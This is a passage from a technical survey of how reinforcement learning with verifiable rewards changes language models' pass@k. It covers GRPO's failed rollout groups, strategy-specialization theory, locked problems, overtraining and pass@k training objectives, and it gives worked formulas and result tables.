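|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 98.4% | 40.1% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 92.4% |
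| 0.05 | 66.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 43.0% | over 99.9% |

The table covers the range of what Zhou calls boundary problems, which the base model solves in less than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. An evaluator who draws 256 samples per problem will find successes on most of these problems, but a training run that draws eight at a time will often find none.

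GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response is wrong. All the rewards are 0, so the group mean and every advantage are also 0, and the update neither reinforces nor discourages the wrong answers. Over 20 passes through the data with groups of 8, the run draws 160 responses to each problem. If the probability p of a correct response stays at 0.002, there is still a 73% chance that none of the 160 is correct.

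If each problem had its own parameters, a problem with no successes would simply stay as hard as it was. In a language model, the same update also includes problems with both correct and incorrect responses, and those change the shared parameters. A small gradient step of size η that raises p on problem A changes p on problem B by approximately

η ∇p_A · ∇p_B,

where ∇p is the direction in parameter space that raises p fastest. If the two directions partly oppose each other, the product is negative and B gets harder. A problem with frequent successes can recover, because its own groups push p back up. A boundary problem rarely gets that push, and each fall in p makes the next success rarer still.

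Zhou simplifies the outcome by assuming that problems whose base success probability p is above a threshold end up always solved, and those below it never solved. If a problem with p = 0.002 ends up never solved, its pass@1 falls by 0.002 and its pass@256 by 0.40, which is the pattern behind a crossover. Zhou acknowledges that the threshold isn't derived from GRPO.

Zhou's evidence is weaker than the argument. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times and found an average pass@256 of 68.3% on Omni-MATH, compared with 69.1% for the base model. The gap is about as large as the standard deviation between runs, 0.7 points. In a separate study of 3,000 problems, Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems but only 201 problems overall, and doesn't explain how the boundary losses can exceed the total. The pass@1 and pass@256 scores of the first GRPO run also match those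 of the 150-step run by Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both benchmarks, although Zhou reports training for 1,000 updates. The formula (1 − p)^G doesn't depend on these results, but the measured losses need independent confirmation.

Groups of failed rollouts also can't directly explain losses on new test problems, because those problems were never in a rollout group. Training changes performance on them only through the model's shared parameters.

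### When problems depend on different strategies

Liu's model describes what a language model shares between problems as a set of solution strategies. The model picks strategy j with probability w_j, and that strategy solves problem x with probability q_xj. The success probability on problem x is therefore

p_x = Σ_j w_j q_xj.

Let f_j be strategy j's average success over all the problems. Liu represents RLVR as an exponential tilt, which changes the strategy's weight from w_j to a value proportional to

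w_j · e^(τ f_j),

where τ measures the amount of training. The factor depends only on how well a strategy does on average. A strategy that is useless on most problems loses weight, even if it is the only one that works on a few.

Ten problems are enough to show the effect. Suppose strategy A solves eight of them half the time and never solves the other two, while strategy B solves only those two, also half the time. The averages are 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. The base model picks A with probability 0.8, and training raises this to 0.996:

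| | Success on A's eight problems | Success on B's two problems | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.340 | 1.000 |
| Trained model | 0.498 | 0.002 | 0.399 | 0.880 |

Every update in this example makes sense if the goal is pass@1, since A's problems outnumber B's by four to one.

Liu's main theorem covers cases like this, which Liu calls exclusive specialization, where every strategy is the only way to solve some problems. The strategy weights must sum to one, so raising any weight means lowering another, and the problems that depend on the lowered strategy get harder. Every gain in pass@1 therefore comes with a loss on at least one problem. The result also holds if other strategies have a small enough chance of solving those problems. It fails if each strategy is merely the best one for some problem, because weight can move from the specialists to a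 generalist strategy that is almost as good on every problem without making any problem harder.

Training can lower the success rate on some problems without making the curves cross. If a problem's success rate drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the model still solves it almost every time in 16 attempts. Liu's second theorem adds a condition called fine coverage, which requires that the base model's hardest problems depend entirely on strategies whose average success is below the base model's pass@1. The tilt always takes weight away from such strategies, so the lowest success probability in the problem set falls. Because the hardest problems determine D(k) once k is large enough, the trained model must eventually fall behind the base model. The curves crossed in all 400 simulated cases that met the condition and in none of the 400 where the hardest problems had a strong backup strategy, although the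 appendix gives a crossover rate of 15% for what appears to be the second kind of case.

These are theorems about a model of training, from a recent preprint. Liu trained no language model, and the only language-model results Liu examines in detail are Zhou's. Nobody has identified a real model's strategies or checked whether they specialize this sharply. The paper's appendix also assumes that every strategy has some chance of success on every problem, which contradicts exclusive specialization and would make fine coverage impossible, since every strategy would have to be worse than the average. The two arguments above don't use this assumption, so dropping it seems to fix the problem.

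In the abstract, Liu claims that removing the crossover eliminates the entire pass@1 gain, but Liu proves this only for training that is not allowed to make any problem harder. Avoiding a crossover is a weaker requirement, and Liu's simulations include models that gain pass@1 and do worse on some problems, yet whose curves never cross the base model's. Liu's theory is therefore compatible with RLVR models such as AceReason, which stayed ahead of its base model throughout Yang's test.

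### A few problems lock onto wrong answers

In Yang's data, ProRL's base model solved two AIME 2024 problems equally often, 14 times each in 128 attempts. After RLVR, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. The difference isn't sampling noise, because splitting ProRL's 128 responses into halves gave 53 and 52 successes out of 64 on the first problem, and none in either half on the second.

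The average success rate on these two problems rose from 11% to 41%, but with 128 attempts the base model solves both and ProRL solves only one. The curves can therefore cross even when hard problems get easier on average, if the success rates on equally difficult problems move far apart. At large k, a near-zero success rate lowers pass@k much more than a high one raises it.

Earlier explanations often treated RLVR as a single curve that converts each base success rate into a trained one, raising the easy problems and lowering the hard ones. Yang tested this on 20 sets of results, including some for programming problems and for models outside the Qwen family, and rejected it for all 20. When Yang fitted a single curve to ProRL's results, the hardest problems appeared to have become harder. When the fitted model allowed problems of equal base difficulty to have different outcomes, the average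 hard problem had improved. After Yang replaced each problem's fitted outcome with the average for its base difficulty, ProRL's crossover disappeared and DeepScaleR's moved from k = 23 to k = 51.

Yang's SFT model also failed the single-curve test, so this kind of spread isn't a sign of RLVR on its own.

In the 32k test, DeepScaleR and ProRL each had 33 locked problems (solved by the base model but never by the trained one) among the 1,060 competition problems. At k = 128 the difference curve is just a count:

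D(128) = (newly solved problems − locked problems) / 1,060.

The published differences imply 12 newly solved problems for DeepScaleR and 11 for ProRL, for net losses of 21 and 22.

Yang removed the locked problems, and both crossovers disappeared. At k = 128 the formula guarantees this result, because only the newly solved problems are left to count. In one control, Yang instead removed problems that weren't locked but had the same base success counts, and the crossovers remained. That is also guaranteed at k = 128, because it changes neither the number of locked problems nor the number of newly solved ones. In a second, more informative control, Yang removed the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved, chosen without looking at the trained model's results. Fewer than half of these were locked, and the curves still crossed. Base difficulty alone therefore doesn't identify the problems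 that cause the crossover.

Some locked problems may just be hard problems that the trained model failed by chance. Yang points to the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR never solved 59% of them and ProRL never solved 44%, while the median success rate on the rest was seven times the base rate. But even if training changed nothing, a model with a true success rate of 1 in 128 on a problem has a 37% chance of failing all 128 new attempts. Excluding the problems with no successes also inflates the measured improvement on the rest. The AIME pair is much better evidence, because a model with an 11% success rate on a problem has less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing it 128 times in a row.

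The token limit, answer formatting and checker errors don't explain the failures on the locked problems. More than 99% of the responses ended normally with a final answer in the required format, and Yang found no correct answers that the checker had missed. The most frequent wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the responses in the 32k runs, compared with 32% on unlocked problems of similar difficulty. In half the cases, it was also the base model's most frequent wrong answer. On one problem from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level questions, 125 of 128 responses gave 89/125 instead of the correct 179/250. Even when the necessary correction appeared in the written reasoning, the model later dropped it and returned to the simpler wrong answer.

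Yang drew 4,352 responses to each of the 22 problems that were locked for ProRL in the earlier 16k test. Nine had at least one success, and the other thirteen still had none.

To find out where the reasoning goes wrong, Yang gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model and let it continue. The test used nine problems that had stayed locked, with 32 continuations per problem at each length:

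| Tokens of the correct solution supplied | Successful continuations |
|---|---|
| 8 to 128 | 0 of 288 at each length |
| 512 | 2 of 288 (0.7%) |
| 2,048 | 6 of 256 (2.3%) |
| 4,096 | 44 of 256 (17.2%) |

Giving ProRL a correct beginning fixed very few of these failures, so its tendency toward the wrong answer persists far into the solution and doesn't only affect how it starts. Yang's main text doesn't report how often the base model finishes correctly from the same beginnings, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from training.

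### Why equally hard problems can separate

Yang gives a mathematical reason why one problem might lock while another of equal difficulty improves. In the two-mode formula, training changes probabilities only through the reward. Suppose training also sharpens the model by raising each response's probability to a power a > 1 before applying the reward factor and rescaling. The outcome then depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on p.

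For example, suppose a is 2 and the reward factor is 5, and take two problems that each have one correct response with probability 0.1. The first problem has a single wrong response with probability 0.9, and the second has 90 wrong responses with probability 0.01 each. The correct response has a weight of 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 in both cases. On the first problem, the wrong response has a weight of 0.9² = 0.81, so success falls from 10% to 6%. On the second, the wrong responses have a total weight of 90 × 0.01² = 0.009, so success rises from 10% to 85%.

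This would explain why many locked problems end up on an answer that the base model already favoured. Exact reward maximisation wouldn't produce the extra sharpening, which most plausibly comes from updates on other problems that make the model concentrate its probability on fewer answers in general. Yang suggests that GRPO amplifies the favoured wrong answer when a group contains no success, but the advantages in such a group are all zero, so any amplification has to come from outside the group.

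Liu's idea of shared strategies offers another explanation. Two problems can have the same base success rate but depend on different strategies, and training can make one strategy more likely and the other less likely. The two explanations are compatible, and no experiment has yet distinguished between them.

### Updates on problems that are already solved

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask which updates could improve pass@k. A small increase in p, the probability that a single sample solves a problem, raises that problem's pass@k at the rate k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 256, this rate is about 150 for p = 0.002 and less than a trillionth for p = 1/8. A problem with one success in a group of eight has an estimated p of 1/8, so its estimated pass@256 is already almost 1. Further updates on it can raise pass@1 but can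 add almost nothing to pass@256. Yuan and colleagues call such updates overtraining with respect to pass@256, and most updates in an ordinary RLVR run are of this kind.

A problem with p = 0.01 produces at least one success in 7.7% of groups of eight, so one success in eight doesn't prove that p is near 1/8. Yuan and colleagues allow for this by averaging the rate over the values of p compatible with the observed successes, assuming beforehand that all values are equally likely. The average is 8.73 for problems with no success in eight, 0.27 for those with one, and below 0.01 for the rest.

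They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs with 8 responses per problem. The share of training problems with seven or eight successes rose from 16% to 64%, so the run spent more and more of its effort on problems it could hardly improve. The average scores on Minerva and OlympiadBench show the cost (in per cent):

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5 | 79.7 |
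| After epoch 5 | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| After epoch 20 | 37.7 | 70.6 |

The first five epochs produced nearly all of the gain in pass@1 and lost 4.5 points at k = 256. The last 15 gained almost nothing at k = 1 and lost another 4.6 points at k = 256. Training for too long therefore explains only about half of the loss, and stopping early wouldn't have prevented the crossover here.

In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems with a particular number of successes in the current group. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes could lower it, and the decline grew with the number of successes. This is direct evidence that training on problems the model already solves can reduce its coverage of others.

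The experiment doesn't apply directly to GRPO. Yuan and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and didn't subtract the group mean, so training on a group of eight failures made all eight answers less likely. GRPO would have made no update on groups of eight failures or eight successes. GRPO still lost coverage in their main comparison, where its pass@256 on MATH500 was 3.2 points below the base model's.

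In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) study how updates on one problem harm performance on another. They call this negative interference and identify it as a key sign of the decline at large k. They also find that RLVR concentrates its learning on problems the model already solves often, which reinforces the model's existing preferences even on problems it hasn't seen. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, in which correct responses that are already likely appear in more groups, receive more reinforcement, and so become more likely still. They credit this account to several earlier papers, including *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* by Fan and colleagues (2026).

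### Where the explanations disagree

These explanations overlap, but they suggest different changes to training. Interference lowers the model's chance of solving some problems, groups without a success leave that drop uncorrected, and long training on solved problems adds to it.

If groups containing only failures were the main cause, larger groups should help. At p = 0.01, a group of 4 contains a success 4% of the time, and a group of 16 does 15% of the time. Yang's GRPO models showed no clear benefit from larger groups, although the error bands were too wide to rule out a modest one. A group of 16 is also small for a problem with p = 0.002, which would need a group of 347 for a 50% chance of a success.

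Zhou's threshold also implies that problems with equal base success rates should have the same outcome, and the AIME pair contradicts this. The idea that missing successes leave a problem unprotected could still hold without the threshold, because luck and the influence of other problems could lead to different outcomes for two equally hard problems.

If the overtraining account is right, redirecting updates toward unsolved problems should remove most of the loss, and the experiment that trained only on problems with no successes supports this. But Liu's theorem implies that, under exclusive specialization, any change in the strategy weights makes some problem harder, whichever problems caused the change. Pass@256 could still rise overall if the problems that become harder are still likely to be solved within 256 attempts.

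SFT also updates parameters that are shared between problems, so it can cause interference too. But the developer supplies a correct solution to every training problem, including those the model almost never solves by itself. SFT therefore has no equivalent of a GRPO group in which every attempt fails, which may partly explain why Yang's SFT model stayed ahead of the base model while the GRPO models fell behind.

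## What does training on pass@k change in the model's updates?

Training on pass@k gives less weight to problems the model already solves and more to problems it rarely solves. It changes the size of each problem's update but not its direction. Long training on solved problems seems to cause much of the coverage loss in ordinary RLVR, so this shift in weight should work against the crossover. Training on pass@k can also lower accuracy on a single attempt, and it doesn't help with a problem while every sampled response is wrong.

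### One weight per problem

A problem with success probability p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k. By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇ pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p.

Pass@k training and ordinary RLVR both follow ∇p, the direction that raises p fastest. In the pass@k gradient, the factor multiplying ∇p is the rate that Yuan and colleagues used to identify overtraining. It contains (1 − p)^(k−1), the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, because an extra success changes the outcome only in that case.

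With k = 8, a problem at p = 0.01 gets a weight of about 7.5 and a problem at p = 0.5 gets about 0.06, a ratio of 119 to 1. The weight equals 1 near p = 0.26, so harder problems count for more than they would under pass@1 and easier ones count for less.

For a single problem, training on pass@k doesn't change the direction of the update, because the weight is never negative. Pass@k also keeps rising until p reaches 1, so the ideal outcome is still a model that solves the problem every time. The two objectives differ only when problems share parameters and improving on one limits improvement on another.

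The model draws its k samples independently, so pass@k on a problem depends only on p, the probability that a single sample is correct. A model with one correct solution at probability 0.3 scores the same as a model with thirty correct solutions at 0.01 each. This limits a common argument for the method, made by Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, that a "smart" model would produce k candidates that differ from one another. Variety helps only when the model can't tell which of several approaches a problem needs, because trying each of them some of the time then works better than always using the one it favours.

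### From sets of responses to single responses

Training has to estimate this gradient from the G responses in a rollout group. The simplest method from Chen, Qin and colleagues splits the group into non-overlapping sets of k responses and gives each set a reward of 1 if it contains at least one correct response. It then computes advantages across the sets, as GRPO does across responses, and assigns each set's advantage to every response in it.

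This is wasteful, since 32 responses make only eight sets of four. It also reinforces wrong responses that happen to share a set with a correct one, which *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls "hitchhiking". The gradient is still correct on average, because wrong responses also land in sets that fail, but each update is noisier.

To test whether pass@k training works because it rewards some wrong responses, Chen, Qin and colleagues flipped the rewards of 10%, 30% or 50% of the wrong responses in ordinary training. Pass@1 and pass@k both got worse as the share rose, so rewarding errors indiscriminately doesn't explain the benefit.

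The second method, bootstrap sampling, can use the same response in more than one set. It draws as many random sets of k responses as there are responses, and each response receives the sum of the advantages of the sets it belongs to. This gives more sets for the same amount of generation, but the random draws add noise.

The third method removes that noise by averaging over every possible set. If c of the G responses are correct, the share of sets with at least one success is

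R = 1 − C(G − c, k) / C(G, k),

which is the usual unbiased pass@k estimator applied to the rollout group. The set rewards have standard deviation √(R(1 − R)). Every set that includes a given correct response succeeds, so a correct response gets the advantage

A⁺ = (1 − R) / √(R(1 − R)).

A set that includes a given wrong response fails only if its other k − 1 members are also wrong. That happens in a share F = C(G − c − 1, k − 1) / C(G − 1, k − 1) of those sets, so a wrong response gets

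A⁻ = (1 − R − F) / √(R(1 − R)).

### One update with 16 responses and k = 4

Suppose 2 of 16 responses are correct. Of the 1,820 possible sets of four, 1,001 contain only wrong responses, so the mean reward R is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.497. A correct response gets an advantage of 0.55 / 0.497 = +1.11. For a wrong response, F, the fraction of sets including it that contain only wrong responses, is 286/455 = 0.629, so its advantage is (0.55 − 0.629) / 0.497 = −0.16. With GRPO, the advantages would be +2.65 for a correct response and −0.38 for a wrong one.

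If 8 of the 16 responses are correct, only 70 sets contain no success, and the advantages shrink to ±0.20, compared with ±1 under GRPO. The last column below sums the absolute advantages of all 16 responses, a rough measure of how much the problem contributes to the model's update.

| Correct responses of 16 | GRPO, correct / wrong | Pass@4, correct / wrong | Total push, GRPO / pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
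| 1 | +3.87 / −0.26 | +1.73 / −0.12 | 7.7 / 3.5 |
| 2 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.11 / −0.16 | 10.6 / 4.4 |
| 4 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.61 / −0.20 | 13.9 / 4.9 |
| 8 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.20 / −0.20 | 16.0 / 3.2 |
| 12 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.02 / −0.07 | 13.9 / 0.6 |

Under GRPO, a problem with 8 correct responses out of 16 has about 50% more weight in the update than one with 2. Under pass@4, it has 28% less. With 13 or more correct responses, every set of four contains a success, so the problem has no effect on the update.

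The ratio between the correct and wrong advantages is the same for both methods in every row. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show why: the closed-form advantages are GRPO's advantages multiplied by a single factor,

√((1 − R)/R) · √(c/(G − c)).

For any one problem, the pass@4 update is the GRPO update multiplied by 0.42 when 2 responses are correct and by 0.20 when 8 are. All the advantages shrink further as k grows, which slows training, but Chen, Qin and colleagues found that a higher learning rate makes up for this. Only the relative sizes of the updates across problems affect what the model ends up learning.

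Chen, Qin and colleagues report that the total push is greatest on problems the model solves 50% of the time in ordinary training and 25% of the time in pass@8 training. The 25% figure seems to be for k = 4, because with their 32 responses per problem, the formulas put the peak at 25% for k = 4 and at 12.5% for k = 8.

### Other estimators of the same gradient

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (PKPO; Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) transforms the rewards and leaves the rest of the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged. A correct response gets a reward of k/G, where G is the number of responses sampled for the problem, and a wrong one gets k/G multiplied by the estimated pass@(k − 1) of the other responses. With 16 responses and k = 4, a correct response always gets 0.25, while a wrong one gets 0.093 if 2 responses are correct and 0.231 if 8 are.

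Wrong responses also receive a reward, but adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, so only the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong responses matters. That gap falls from 0.157 to 0.019 as the number of correct responses rises from 2 to 8. Walder and Karkhanis prove that the gradient estimate is unbiased for any k up to G, so a developer can start with a large k and reduce it during training.

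In the version used for most experiments, wrong responses get 0, and a correct response gets credit only for the sets in which every other response is wrong. That credit is 0.20 when 2 responses are correct and 0.031 when 8 are.

The same idea extends to partial credit, such as the share of unit tests a program passes. The objective is then max@k, the expected best reward among k responses. Suppose one model always scores 6 and another scores 0 or 10 with equal probability. The first has the higher average score, but the second's best score in two attempts averages 7.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore call max@k risk-seeking. Their method, RSPO, weights each response by its marginal contribution, the average amount by which it raises the best reward when added to k − 1 others. For rewards of 1 and 0, this again gives k(1 − p)^(k−1). They estimate (1 − p)^(k−1) by C(G − c, k − 1) / C(G − 1,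 k − 1), which also appears in the second PKPO version.

This kind of credit is never negative, so its average over a rollout group is positive whenever it carries any signal. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that this offset adds noise to the gradient. They subtract from each response's credit the average credit that the other responses would have earned without it in the group. The advantages then sum to zero in every group, and gradient variance fell by 77% on one 3-billion-parameter model. In the worked example, their advantages are +0.73 for correct responses and −0.10 for incorrect ones when 2 responses are correct, and ±0.05 when 8 are. Within each group, these are proportional to GRPO's advantages and to those of Chen, Qin and colleagues, so the methods differ only in how much weight they give one problem relative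 to another.

### What each method maximises

Thrampoulidis and colleagues turn this observation into a general result. If the weights in an update depend only on a problem's success rate, then with many responses per problem the method maximises the average of some function F(p), which they call a surrogate reward. Its slope F′(p) is the weight on ∇p. The table gives that weight for k = 8:

| Method | F(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
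|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward (pass@1) | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| PKPO, RSPO | pass@8 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | under 0.001 |
| Chen, Qin and colleagues | (1/4) arcsin √(pass@8) | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.001 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it doesn't maximise average pass@1 exactly. It already gives a problem at p = 0.01 five times the weight of one at p = 0.5. That ratio is 28 for the closed-form method of Chen, Qin and colleagues and 119 for the exact pass@8 gradient.

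Pass@k training differs from GRPO mainly in that it nearly stops updating the model on problems it already solves, which is also the remedy that the overtraining account suggests. As p approaches 1, GRPO's weight rises again, while the pass@8 weights almost vanish. The methods are much closer on hard problems, where GRPO favours p = 0.01 over p = 0.1 more strongly (3 to 1) than the exact pass@8 gradient does (2 to 1). With small rollout groups, the estimated success rates are noisy, so the actual weights can differ from these.

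Developers can get much the same effect without using pass@k. Chen, Qin and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of advantage, with the pass@k share equal to the problem's success rate c/G. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, unless k is small relative to G, this mixture is nearly the same as multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1 − c/G. The developers of Kimi 1.5 achieved the equivalent by sampling each training problem in proportion to one minus its success rate. If pass@k training might hide the crossover, so might any training that gives hard problems more weight.

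### Where the signal runs out

The formula gives the greatest weight to the problems with the lowest p, but that weight has no effect unless the model samples a correct response. If p = 0.002, about 94% of rollout groups of 32 contain no success. All the advantages in such a group are zero, as under GRPO, and remain zero when multiplied by 8.

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is a good diagnostic but a poor training objective. For each problem, the pass@k gradient is a rescaled pass@1 gradient, so it adds no new search direction. The signal is missing when the model always fails, which is when a signal would help most, and it fades when the model nearly always succeeds. Yu also considers a problem with two separate kinds of correct solution. If the model produces the second kind with probability below some small ε, then k samples include it with probability at most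 about kε. Training keeps reinforcing the first kind until pass@k is hardly higher than pass@1 and the extra samples add little. Yu recommends rewarding exploration directly.

Groups in which every sample fails provide no training signal, so pass@k training can leave the hardest boundary problems unprotected, which matters for detection. The fading signal at high success rates is less of an objection because it prevents overtraining. If the aim is to preserve coverage, this is probably the objective's most useful property.

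Averaged over many problems, the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 can point in different, even opposite, directions, so Yu's claim that the pass@k objective offers no distinct signal holds only for a single problem.

### How pass@k training can lower pass@1

The earlier ten-problem example shows how this happens. The base model picks strategy A, which works on eight of the problems, with probability w = 0.8, and otherwise picks B, which works on the other two. Suppose training can change only w:

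| | w | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.80 | 0.340 | 0.900 |
| Best possible pass@1 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.797 |
| Best possible pass@8 | 0.65 | 0.294 | 0.923 |

Training on pass@1 moves the model towards A, and training on pass@8 moves it towards B. Eight attempts are already enough to solve A's problems nearly every time, so the model can give up some accuracy on them to improve its chance on B's two problems. In this example, pass@k training preserves variety because the model has to solve different problems with one set of weights.

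Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, give the general condition. For each problem x, they define an agreement score a(x), the inner product of that problem's ∇p with the gradient of average pass@1. A negative score means that getting better at x makes average pass@1 worse. The inner product of the two overall gradients is then

∇pass@k · ∇pass@1 = average of k(1 − p)^(k−1) · a(x).

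The weights can make this average negative if the problems with negative scores are hard enough to outweigh the others. A small step that raises pass@k then lowers pass@1. Without the weights, the average equals the squared length of the pass@1 gradient, so it can't be negative.

Larger k makes this conflict more likely if the conflicting problems are all harder than the rest. For example, a problem at p = 0.05 has 1.9 times the weight of one at p = 0.5 when k = 2, and 89 times the weight when k = 8. Barakat and colleagues derive a threshold for k beyond which the gradients must conflict, but they acknowledge that the assumption behind it about which problems are hard may not always hold.

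Barakat and colleagues looked for the conflict in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using MATH problems that each model either almost always or almost never solved. The hard problems mostly had negative agreement scores, the easy ones had positive scores, and the overall inner product was negative for both models. This is suggestive, but they left out all problems of medium difficulty and computed the gradients only for the final hidden layer. The weights on the easy problems were also close to zero, so the result depends almost entirely on the scores of 86 hard problems for one model and 29 for the other.

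A training experiment gives more direct evidence. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 five times, each time with 2,000 MATH problems. They updated only small added matrices (LoRA adapters) and tested on 500 other problems. The cosine in the last column is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposite:

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine between the gradients |
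|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% margin of about half a point. The gradients began to conflict early and continued to conflict while pass@1 fell, as the theory predicts.

Other results are mixed. Walder and Karkhanis found slightly lower pass@1 when they trained with a larger k, while Chen, Qin and colleagues report that pass@k training does not harm pass@1 and often improves it. A likely reason is that the models started with different success rates. Chen, Qin and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles of which it initially solved only about 5% in one attempt. If nearly all problems have p below 0.05, their pass@8 weights all lie between 5.6 and 8, and the pass@8 gradient points in almost the same direction as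 the pass@1 gradient. The model that Barakat and colleagues used already solved 70% of its test problems in one attempt, so the reweighting could change the gradient's direction far more.

### What this predicts for the crossover

The following prediction is an inference from these mechanisms, and none of the papers above derives it. Ordinary RLVR makes the model more reliable on easier problems but less successful on boundary problems. Pass@k training penalizes the opposite trade-off less, because a modest drop in success rate on an easy problem hardly affects pass@k. Declines in success rate should therefore shift from hard problems to easy ones. The trained model's lead at k = 1 should shrink, its results at larger k should improve, and the crossover should move to a larger k or vanish.

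The crossover could even reverse. In the ten-problem example, the model trained for pass@8 trails its base model up to five attempts and leads from six onward. The training run by Barakat and colleagues shows the same pattern, with D(1) at −2.4 points and D(8) at +1.65. The crossover test would not classify either model as RLVR-trained.

A crossover remains possible at values of k above the one used in training, because pass@8 changes little when a rare success becomes extremely rare. Suppose training raises one problem from p = 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers five others from 0.01 to 0.0001. Averaged over the six problems, D(8) is still +0.007, so the training objective has improved. But the trained model falls below the base model at k = 9, and D(256) is −0.75. Under the ordinary pass@1 objective, the same gain would outweigh up to 40 such losses, so training with k = 8 limits these losses much more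 strictly but doesn't rule them out. Training with a larger k should move the crossover to a higher k, but it requires larger rollout groups.

A model can still lose individual problems even when its pass@k curve no longer crosses the base model's. Failed groups still do not protect the hardest problems, and Liu's theorem about specialised strategies applies whichever objective changes their weights. Newly solved problems can offset locked ones in the total. A model with 33 of each would show no deficit at the largest k, even though it had lost as many problems as DeepScaleR did in Yang's 32k test.

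## Does pass@k-objective training remove the crossover?

Training on pass@k gives a higher pass@k than ordinary RLVR, and in most published comparisons the trained model also scores above its base model. These comparisons don't establish that the crossover is gone, because most use 8 to 32 attempts per problem, and many of the RLVR models Yang tested did not fall behind their base models until somewhere between about 20 and 230 attempts. Training on pass@k removed about half of the crossovers that ordinary RLVR had produced at small k.

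### Three claims that need different evidence

A paper can show that pass@k training beats ordinary RLVR at large k without testing the base model. Suppose the base model solves 70% of problems in 256 attempts, an ordinary RLVR model 60% and a pass@k-trained model 65%. The pass@k-trained model clearly improves on the ordinary RLVR model, but its curve still crosses the base model's.

To show that the trained model scores at least as high as its base model at a given k, a paper has to report the base model's score at that k. The base model could still score higher at larger k.

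The claim that the curves never cross at any k is much stronger, and sampling alone can't establish it. For each p from 0 to 1, Liu finds the share of problems on which each model's success probability is at most p, then subtracts the base model's share from the trained model's. As k increases, D(k), the gap between the pass@k curves, can change sign no more often than this difference in shares does as p increases. So if the trained model's share is never larger than the base model's at any p, the curves can't cross.

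Checking this condition requires measuring success probabilities close to zero. On a fixed set of problems, the model with the lowest success probability on any problem has the lower pass@k once k is large enough, regardless of the other problems. If that probability is one in a million, an examiner would need around a million samples on that problem to notice. A more useful test for detection is whether the curves cross within a stated budget, such as 4,096 samples per problem.

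### What the experiments measured

Chen, Qin and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and a vision-language model. They compared each with its starting checkpoint and with the same checkpoint after ordinary RLVR. Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with PKPO, using 16 responses per problem, and tested them on held-out problems. Their results are averaged over three runs and don't include an untrained model. In their pass@8 experiment, Barakat and colleagues measured the model before and after training in five runs and found that pass@1 fell as pass@8 rose.

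The last three columns give pass@1 / pass@k in per cent, at the largest k tested:

| Source | Starting checkpoint | Test | k in training | Largest k tested | Base model | Ordinary RLVR | Pass@k training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Qin and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AIME, OlymMATH | not given | at least 17 | 1.1 / 10.8 | 5.1 / 10.9 | 5.0 / 15.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | same | not given | at least 17 | 1.0 / 9.3 | 2.0 / 12.5 | 3.0 / 17.0 |
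| | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | same | not given | at least 17 | 12.6 / 35.1 | 21.2 / 48.7 | 20.9 / 52.9 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | same | not given | at least 17 | 24.6 / 54.9 | 28.8 / 57.6 | 29.0 / 60.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Enigmata puzzles | not given | 8 | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Enigmata puzzles | not given | 8 | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 |
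| | Seed1.5-VL-Small | questions with images | not given | 8 | 62.9 / 76.4 | 63.7 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 80.0 |
| Walder and Karkhanis | Gemma-2-2B | MATH | 8 | 16 | – | 15.9 / 35.0 | 14.2 / 40.7 |
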